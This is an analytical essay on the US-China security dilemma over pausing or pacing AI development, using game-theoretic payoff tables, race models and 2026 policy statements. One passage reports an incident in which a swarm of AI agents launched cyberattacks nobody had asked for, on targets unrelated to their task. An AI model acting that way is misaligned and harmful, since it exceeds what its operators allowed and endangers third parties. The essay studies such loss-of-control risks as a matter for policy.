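# The United States, China and the security dilemma of slowing AI for safety

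## What the security dilemma is and what slowing AI would mean

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Officials in both countries have said that people must stay in control of AI, and some of the people who build it want to slow down so that safety work can keep up. But a country that slows down has no assurance that the other will too. Slowing AI for safety is therefore partly an engineering problem and partly the much older problem of how states that distrust each other can show restraint.

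Suppose a government's scientists warn that AI systems are improving faster than anyone is learning to control them. The government comes to believe that pausing large training runs (the long computations in which a model acquires its abilities) for six months would make the world safer, including for its own citizens. It can order its own companies to stop, but it can't see inside its rival's data centres. If both countries stop, they have six more months to work on safety. But if the rival secretly continues, the first government loses half a year to it and may not find out until the rival's next model appears. So it keeps training as insurance. Officials on the other side, reasoning in much the same way, see the new data centres going up and decide to keep training too.

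### The security dilemma

*Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) introduced the term "security dilemma" for a problem Herz thought was as old as human society. He argued that it arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries that another may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to be safe. This makes the others less safe, and they have to "prepare for the worst" by gathering power too. Since nobody ever feels entirely secure, the process has no natural end, and it can happen without anybody wanting a war.

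Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows or move to a better neighbourhood without making other people less safe. States have fewer options of that kind.

One of Jervis's examples is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Any fleet big enough for that could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, and the Germans knew that their own trade and colonies would be vulnerable in a quarrel. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British concluded that it could only be meant for use against them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer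 Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

Chinese scholars have also studied the concept. 员 (2015), writing in a Peking University journal, traced how Herz's thinking about it developed and noted that a later scholar, Alan Collins, had found four common definitions.

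*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) takes from Jervis two conditions that affect how severe the dilemma is: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. With AI, these preparations look hard to tell apart, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the engineer who patches a network and the intruder who breaks into it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models in use for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may mean this sincerely, but officials in Beijing still have to plan for the other things a country could do with such a lead.

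Plain rivalry differs from a security dilemma, though the two can look identical from outside. In a security dilemma, both states would accept restraint if each could be sure the other would too, but doubt stops them. Jervis argues that inspection eases this dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. In plain rivalry, at least one state wants the benefits of being ahead, such as wealth or the power to coerce. It would keep racing even with a perfect view into the other's laboratories, so inspection does very little to restrain it.

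Governments have made the mistake in both directions. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that any nation which felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis treats this as a failure of empathy, because Acheson assumed everyone knew the alliance was defensive and so took objections to it as evidence of bad intentions. In the 1930s British leaders, with the origins of the First World War on their minds, made the opposite mistake and believed that Hitler had limited grievances and could be reassured.

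Both doubt and ambition shape the relationship between the United States and China over AI. Bessent said in November 2026 that talks between the two governments were meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which fits a security dilemma. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covered his speech, also reported that President Donald Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Better information about Chinese laboratories wouldn't by itself remove that motive. How much an agreement could achieve depends a good deal on how far each side is driven by doubt and how far by ambition.

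### What would slow down

The mildest way to slow AI is to delay a release. A company finishes a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) and keeps it from customers while testers look for dangers and engineers add safeguards. Outsiders can't misuse the model while it is withheld. Delay matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer can't recall copies after release. But the company can still use an unreleased model, including to build the next one, so a delay doesn't stop AI from speeding up its own development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors.

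Delaying a training run is a deeper kind of slowdown, because no one has the new model in the meantime. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted time to improve the security of the model's parameters and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the decision, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on that post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may also slow AI development without stopping a training run.

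A cap on capabilities lets training continue but sets a limit that developers may not exceed, or may exceed only after showing adequate safeguards. The limit can be on the level of ability or the rate of improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes limiting the rate through legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would take over the work of improving AI. Either kind of cap needs a measure of capability that people can agree on, or a stand-in such as compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

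Halting research is the widest version. A rule that covers only large training runs leaves researchers free to run small experiments and to find methods that get more out of the same compute, so progress can continue underneath it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accordingly asks for a pause on AI research and development as such. (Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development.)

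A pause is a halt to a named part of AI development, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei distinguishes the two, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026) nevertheless described his company's decision as a "training delay" in the headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and StanislavKrym's headline called it a pause. The decision is consistent with Amodei's position, since Anthropic held back one run for some weeks and went on developing AI in the meantime. But when somebody says they support "a pause", their position is unclear until they say what would stop.

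Stopping anything is worthwhile only if people use the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous model behaves. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

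### Who would slow down

A single company can slow down without anyone else's agreement, but its competitors can carry on, which limits how long it will hold back and how much good slowing down does. Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

For a whole country to slow, all of its frontier companies have to hold back together. They may not be free to arrange this themselves, as Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A country that is ahead can slow for roughly as long as its lead lasts before the other catches up. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and concludes that the United States probably couldn't do it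 alone. A country that is behind falls further behind with each month that it slows by itself.

If both countries slow and each can tell whether the other is keeping its word, neither has to fear being overtaken. Checking this is called verification, and the government in the example at the start had no way to do it. The two countries could agree to slow by treaty, or each could hold back for as long as it sees the other doing so. One country could also slow first. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to signal to China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Amodei's plan starts with companies giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, moves on to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though he says the steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

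A government can also try to slow its rival instead of itself, for example through export controls, which limit sales of chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology abroad. On November 20, 2026, Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department had moved earlier that week to restrict Chinese access further, including to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. If such controls work, they give the leading country more time to slow down without losing its lead. They also make the other country less secure, and it cannot know that its rival will use the time for safety.

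### The actors and the risks they name

The actors that matter are the two governments and the leading AI laboratories. Trump and President Xi Jinping lead the governments, and below them are officials such as Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who met in New York in September 2026. The laboratories are mostly private companies. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Governments can sign agreements and pass laws, but the companies train the models and know what is in them. The companies may also act before governments do. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace.

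Loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, is the risk that both sides raise most plainly. Amodei's main example is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. The governments use more general language. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". In November, Xi similarly urged Washington and Beijing to address AI's security risks together and ensure that humans stay in control of it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Leaders could make such statements whether or not they fear runaway AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported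 that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

The most specific common ground between the United States and China is avoiding military accidents. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The worry is that an automated system could misread a situation and start a fight that neither government chose.

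The two governments have less shared language on misuse by third parties, such as criminals or terrorists who use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that they discussed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. An attack by such a group could well count as one. Experts in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) name cybersecurity as a vulnerability that both countries share, but when Bessent brings up cyberattacks, he is talking about Chinese models.

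A government can acknowledge a risk from AI without committing to slow down. At the November meeting where Xi asked for coordination on safety, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

### How the two sides talk

Diplomats distinguish between Track 1 talks, which are between officials, and Track 2 talks, which are between experts with no official authority. The meeting between Bessent and He was Track 1, while a workshop where American and Chinese computer scientists compared ways of testing models would be Track 2. People in Track 2 talks can speak more freely because they can't commit their governments to anything, but this also means that any understanding they reach binds nobody until officials adopt it. Talks on either track may lead to confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test. These small steps reduce misunderstanding without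 limiting either side's capabilities.

After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout, and the two can differ. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both readouts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would come "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" whose next exchange would come "in November 2026". *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also uses only "artificial intelligence". The names differ because Trump dislikes the word AI and has had his administration call the technology "super intelligence" instead. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for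 a system far more capable than any human. An American official who speaks of managing the risks of super intelligence may therefore mean only the models already on sale.

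## Why fear of being overtaken can defeat a pause both sides want

Two governments must each decide whether to pause their large training runs without seeing what the other is doing. Each government's choice depends on how it ranks the four possible outcomes and how likely it thinks the other is to pause. Assigning numbers to the outcomes shows how much trust a pause needs. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody has measured what a pause is worth to Washington or Beijing, and different numbers would change the thresholds below.

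| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Pausing alone | 0 | 0 |
| Racing alone | 3 | 5 |

The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in a government's payoff for racing while its rival pauses. In the assurance game that payoff is 3, so the government prefers a joint pause, which is worth 4 in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 5, so the government would rather race alone. The worst outcome in both games is to pause while the rival pulls ahead.

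In the assurance game, let *p* be the probability that the other side pauses. A government that pauses gets 4 if the other side pauses too and 0 if it races, for an expected payoff of 4*p*. A government that races gets 3 if the other side pauses and 2 if it races, for an expected payoff of 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. Two governments that prefer a joint pause to every other outcome will therefore both race if each thinks the other has a 60% chance of pausing.

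Jervis illustrates this with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who doubts the others may run off after a rabbit. Voicing the doubt doesn't help, because it gives the others reason to think he is about to leave.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has an average payoff of 2 + 3*p*, and pausing would be better only if *p* were above 2. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, racing is better even for a government that is certain its rival will pause.

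People disagree about which column describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma case for racing, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest. The motive for racing can also change. Fear that Germany would get there first helped drive the American atomic bomb project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to a book by Daniel Ellsberg cited in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

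People can also disagree about how bad it is to pause alone. The Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought their country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. The programme's supporters, Jervis recounts, thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain". In the table, this is a disagreement about the payoff of 0 for pausing alone. If that payoff were 1, the threshold in the assurance game would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, but in the prisoner's dilemma racing would still be the better choice.

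### What detection changes

Now suppose a pauser has some chance of discovering, while it can still catch up, that the other side is racing. Call this chance *d*. If the pauser finds out, it starts racing too, and both get 2. Pausing against a racer is then worth 2*d* on average instead of 0. Racing against a pauser is worth 3 − *d* in the assurance game and 5 − 3*d* in the prisoner's dilemma. Working through the same comparison as before, pausing pays in the assurance game if

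*p* > (2 − 2*d*) / (3 − *d*)

and in the prisoner's dilemma if

*p* > (2 − 2*d*) / (1 + *d*).

| Chance of timely detection (*d*) | Assurance game: pause if *p* is above | Prisoner's dilemma: pause if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | never |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Detection reduces both the honest side's loss and the cheat's gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it does no good until the chance of being caught exceeds 1/3. A government that is certain its rival will pause gains 1 by cheating if it goes undetected (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 if it is caught (2 instead of 4), so above that threshold it does better on average by pausing. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which each government's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause.

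A harsher penalty would lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers who get nothing if they are caught ignoring safety precautions, because nobody will adopt their products. If a government caught cheating also got 0 instead of 2, the chance of detection would only need to exceed 1/5. But a country doesn't depend on its rival to buy its models, so the penalty would have to come from somewhere else.

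Even very good detection isn't enough to start a pause. At *d* = 0.8, a government that is sure its rival will race still gets 2 by racing and only 1.6 by pausing. Monitoring can also produce errors. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish doubt about what an adversary wants from faulty observation of what it does, and treat both as possible causes of conflict. If one side wrongly concludes that the other is cheating in a quarter of honest pauses, and both then go back to racing, an honest pause is worth 3.5 on average. At *d* = 0.5, cheating in the prisoner's dilemma is also worth 3.5, so pausing no longer has an advantage.

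Jervis also suggests limiting the damage by breaking one big transaction into a series of small ones. Two governments might agree to a one-month pause and renew it five times instead of committing to six months at once. Neither could lose much in any one month, and a government that cheated for a month's advantage would give up the rest of the arrangement.

### How much care to take while racing

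A country that doesn't pause still has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this choice. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a ceiling μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

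A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. When μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

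| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams raise the risk of disaster, and, more surprisingly, so does more knowledge about capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands might be about to win anyway, so it has a lot to lose by cutting corners. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut corners because they have little chance otherwise. When everybody's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. That is just low enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own precautions further. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

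There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can also reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation was close to total ignorance, since developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. By late 2026, Amodei had put a figure on the American lead, which suggests a race closer to the bottom row.

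But in their model the best score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu and colleagues add decisiveness, *m*, which measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. With a performance lead of 0.2, their formula gives the leader an 88% chance of winning at *m* = 10 but only 55% at *m* = 1. When luck matters that much, cutting corners improves a state's chances very little. In their worked example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above 6. Below that, the larger effect of public knowledge is that states which learn they are far apart compete less hard.

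Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the Americans that they were beaten. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up its own production. When the United States learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to show how the model works, so it isn't a test of the model.

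Knowledge helps in the pause game but can hurt in the race models because the two involve different kinds of knowledge. In the pause game, a government that can detect what its rival is *doing* can make its own restraint depend on the rival's. In the race models, governments learn how *good* the rival is, and neither side can promise anything. (Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role where agreements are possible.) An inspector who confirms that a training run has stopped makes a pause safer. If the same inspector also reveals that the rival is only weeks behind, the leader may cut more corners once the pause ends. Without an agreement, governments may get neither kind of knowledge, since racing is likely to promote secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out.

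*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better, and each may catch up with the other over time. Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the states are and how weak the laggard is. If enmity is high and the state that is behind has a decent chance of winning with what it already has, it will gamble, and the danger falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, it holds back, and the danger rises as the gap closes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency in people. Participants who were behind leaned more towards unsafe development, and they also responded to what their opponent had done before. Players in a laboratory game aren't governments, but the result gives some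 reason to think the laggard's gamble is more than a product of the model's assumptions.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their low-enmity examples, both states hold back from the most powerful version of the technology when each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but always use it when the risk is below about 17%. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% may therefore leave everyone in more danger. Lowering it further does help, because both states are already using the technology. In the model, more enmity never reduces the danger and often increases it.

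A leader might also offer a laggard benefits for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides keep gaining from it. When the prize for being ahead is large, however, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

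### Attack, defence and telling them apart

So far the zero for pausing alone has been an assumption. In practice it depends on what a country can do with a lead, the first of Jervis's two variables. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an opponent's forces and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis splits this into two questions: whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait.

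AI could favor either defense or offense. If engineers with a slightly older model can patch their networks faster than intruders with a newer one can break in, a country can be six months behind and still be fairly safe, so pausing alone is unpleasant but bearable. Pausing alone is much more dangerous if a short lead lets the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, which is one of the possibilities that Stafford and colleagues raise.

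The second variable is whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis says that where they can, peaceful states can recognise each other, get some warning of an attack, and agree to ban the weapons that are mainly good for attacking. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each gave up part of what it would have needed to attack the other. It is hard to think of an equivalent bargain for large training runs, because a finished model could be used for either attack or defence. Protecting a model's parameters from theft is probably closer to pure defence, so each country could do more of it without alarming the other.

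Jervis calls a world "doubly dangerous" when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell the two apart. He thinks Europe before 1914 came close. Europe's leaders expected quick, cheap victories, but trenches and machine guns had given defence an overwhelming advantage. Their mistaken belief was enough to make them arm and mobilise against each other. Similarly, a belief in Washington or Beijing that a few months' lead in AI will settle everything can drive a race whether or not it is true.

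Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that a greater advantage for attackers does not always make states worse off. In their account, the welfare of states is U-shaped. It is highest when defence has a large advantage, falls as attack becomes easier, and partly recovers as attack becomes easier still.

### Costly signals

A government can try to raise its rival's *p* by proving that it means what it says. Promises alone don't do this, because a government that planned to cheat would make them too. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

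Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, model two states playing a two-round game with lower stakes in the first round. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, as in the assurance game, while a hostile state prefers exploitation, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither knows which kind it faces. If the first-round stakes are very low, a hostile state also cooperates, to lure its rival into trusting it in the second round. If they are too high, a benign state that distrusts its rival doesn't dare to cooperate. Between these extremes there is always a range where only benign states cooperate, because cooperating exposes both kinds to the same loss if they are exploited, but a hostile state also gives up the gain from exploiting its rival.

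This gives a way to judge proposals such as Lifland's, in which the United States pauses first. If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead, a six-week pause is a weak signal, because a government set on supremacy could also pause that long and keep its lead. A six-month pause would be far more convincing, but a sincere government might not risk it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that Washington is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy government would pause first 80% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20%. If Washington does pause first, Beijing should raise its estimate to about 73%. If Beijing expects trustworthy governments to keep to a joint pause and untrustworthy ones to cheat, that estimate is high enough to pass the 2/3 threshold in the assurance game.

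When Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play Kydd's game, signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as the theory predicts. But even the most credible signals left players with a good deal of doubt, and pairs of benign players still often competed. Low initial trust made cooperation much harder, which is a bad sign for Washington and Beijing, although in theory benign states can reassure each other however little trust they start with. Jervis also warns that if a state seems to have no choice but to cooperate, the other may demand extra concessions.

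### Changing the assumptions

The payoff table leaves out the possibility that an AI escapes control and harms the country that built it. Let *r* be the chance that a race, by one country or both, ends in a disaster worth 0 to everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *r*) and racing together 2(1 − *r*). Once *r* is above 20%, racing alone is worth less than a joint pause, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game even without detection. At *r* = 50%, a government should pause if it thinks the other side is more than 40% likely to pause.

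The two sides would still need to trust each other. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know that a disaster would ruin them too, but they cut corners anyway because, when enmity is high, losing is about as bad. Shared danger can also give them a reason to hurry. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a leader sometimes takes more risk to finish before a reckless rival causes a disaster that hits both. That motive disappears if a failure harms only the state responsible for it, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), where the danger falls on the developer who skipped precautions. But losing control of a very capable AI seems likely to harm other states too.

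If racing together became worse than pausing alone, while racing alone remained the most attractive outcome, the game would change again, this time to Chicken. In Chicken, each side wants the other to give way and tries to look as if it will never stop. Declarations that a country will win the AI race whatever happens make some sense in that game, even from leaders who would back down.

Governments may also disagree about *r*. One might put it at 50% and another at 10%. The sceptical government values racing alone at 4.5, so in the prisoner's dilemma it will race whatever its rival does. The worried government knows this and races as well, although it thinks disaster is as likely as not. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that when states differ in how much they mind a disaster, the more careful state lowers its own safety in response to a careless rival. The less worried government therefore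 largely determines how fast both go, which is why Trump's dismissal of the danger matters. Detection can partly make up for the disagreement. If the chance that its rival would detect its racing in time were above 19%, even the sceptical government would join a pause with a partner it fully trusted.

Finally, a national pause depends on every frontier company keeping to it. If a country has four such companies and each has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only 66%, just under the 2/3 that the assurance game requires. A government order with real penalties would make the companies' behaviour less independent and raise that figure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Several of the programmes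 were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could have reached the frontier, so a pause would depend on a smaller number.

Competition at home can also be fiercer than competition abroad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the Armstrong model to firms. Each firm is tempted to cut safety to improve its chance of winning, and doing so encourages its competitors to do the same. By Amodei's figures, the leading American companies are closer to each other than the United States is to China. In a model where the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, a company may cut safety more because of a competitor in the same city than because of one in China. However, an American company probably minds losing to another American company less than the US government minds losing to China, which would make competition at home less fierce. Even if both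 governments kept an agreement perfectly, the companies would continue to race each other unless it bound them too.

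## The case for keeping the American lead

The Trump administration and some of the people most worried about AI agree that the United States should stay ahead of China, but they want the lead for different purposes. The administration wants to keep building at full speed and expects that winning will resolve any dangers that arise. Amodei and Anthropic want to slow down, and they think a country can only do that if it is well ahead.

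### The case against any slowdown

Vice-President JD Vance gave the administration's view at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He told the other governments that the future of AI would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would let those states into the buyers' information networks. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan compared competition in AI to the space race, and its main proposals were to speed up innovation, build data centres and persuade other countries to adopt American technology. It also called for government tests of frontier models for national security risks and for research into controlling them, both to be done alongside rapid development.

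Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, and Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted some need for regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

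Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the same day that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) adds that he was happy for companies to slow down without the government telling them to. He rejected a transnational regulator, though he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another".

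The case for keeping the American lead depends on three claims: that a lead is decisive, that China would keep developing AI if the United States stopped, and that a lead is the best defence against hostile uses of AI.

Trump asserts that a lead is decisive. Amodei argues the point more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He imagines a data centre with the abilities of 100 million geniuses, whose owner can assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and weapons research. He suggests that a country without such a system, or only three years behind, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

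Three years is much longer than anyone's estimate of the current American lead, so the comparison doesn't show that a few months would be decisive. They might be if small leads grow. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that they do, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and its models then help to build their successors. But Anthropic also dislikes the word "race", since it suggests a finish line after which somebody has won for good. The company expects a continuing contest. A country that loses a few months by slowing down can recover in a long contest, but the same delay just before a finish line could make it lose permanently.

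If China were certain to carry on, the United States should race, because pausing alone is its worst outcome in both games in the last section's payoff table. Anthropic cites the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has spent on AI and semiconductors as evidence of China's determination. This spending shows that China badly wants the technology, but not that it would refuse to stop if the United States stopped too. An administration that rejects a pause can't find out whether China would join one.

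Bessent's November 2026 claim about defence has better evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack by itself. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. So the lead gave defenders a head start, but they got it because Anthropic temporarily withheld the model from general release, which is a mild way of slowing down.

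Someone who fears losing control of AI could still accept the administration's conclusion. If China carries on, an American pause doesn't prevent a runaway AI. It only makes it more likely that the runaway AI comes from a Chinese laboratory, perhaps a less careful one. The argument is weakest on the danger from America's own racing. In the last section's prisoner's dilemma, a joint pause became better than racing alone once the chance of disaster passed 20%. The administration avoids this difficulty by treating the danger as small. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies dismiss the concerns as overblown or self-serving.

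### Using a lead to slow down

Amodei thinks the danger is real and that a lead matters. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the "critical period" for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years. He saw no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during that period. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House, makes a similar point in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says China has the engineers, the power and the capital, so "it's just about the hardware, and it's for this window". On this view, export controls only need to hold China back until the most dangerous period is over.

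Anthropic's May paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has stopped chip smuggling and the copying of American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has done nothing and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies sell cheap, good-enough systems around the world, and the Chinese state adopts AI faster than its rivals do.

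Anthropic expects the close race to be worse for safety too. Companies with a rival close behind feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate in case they fall behind. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, but in the model of Stafford and colleagues a close race is sometimes safer.

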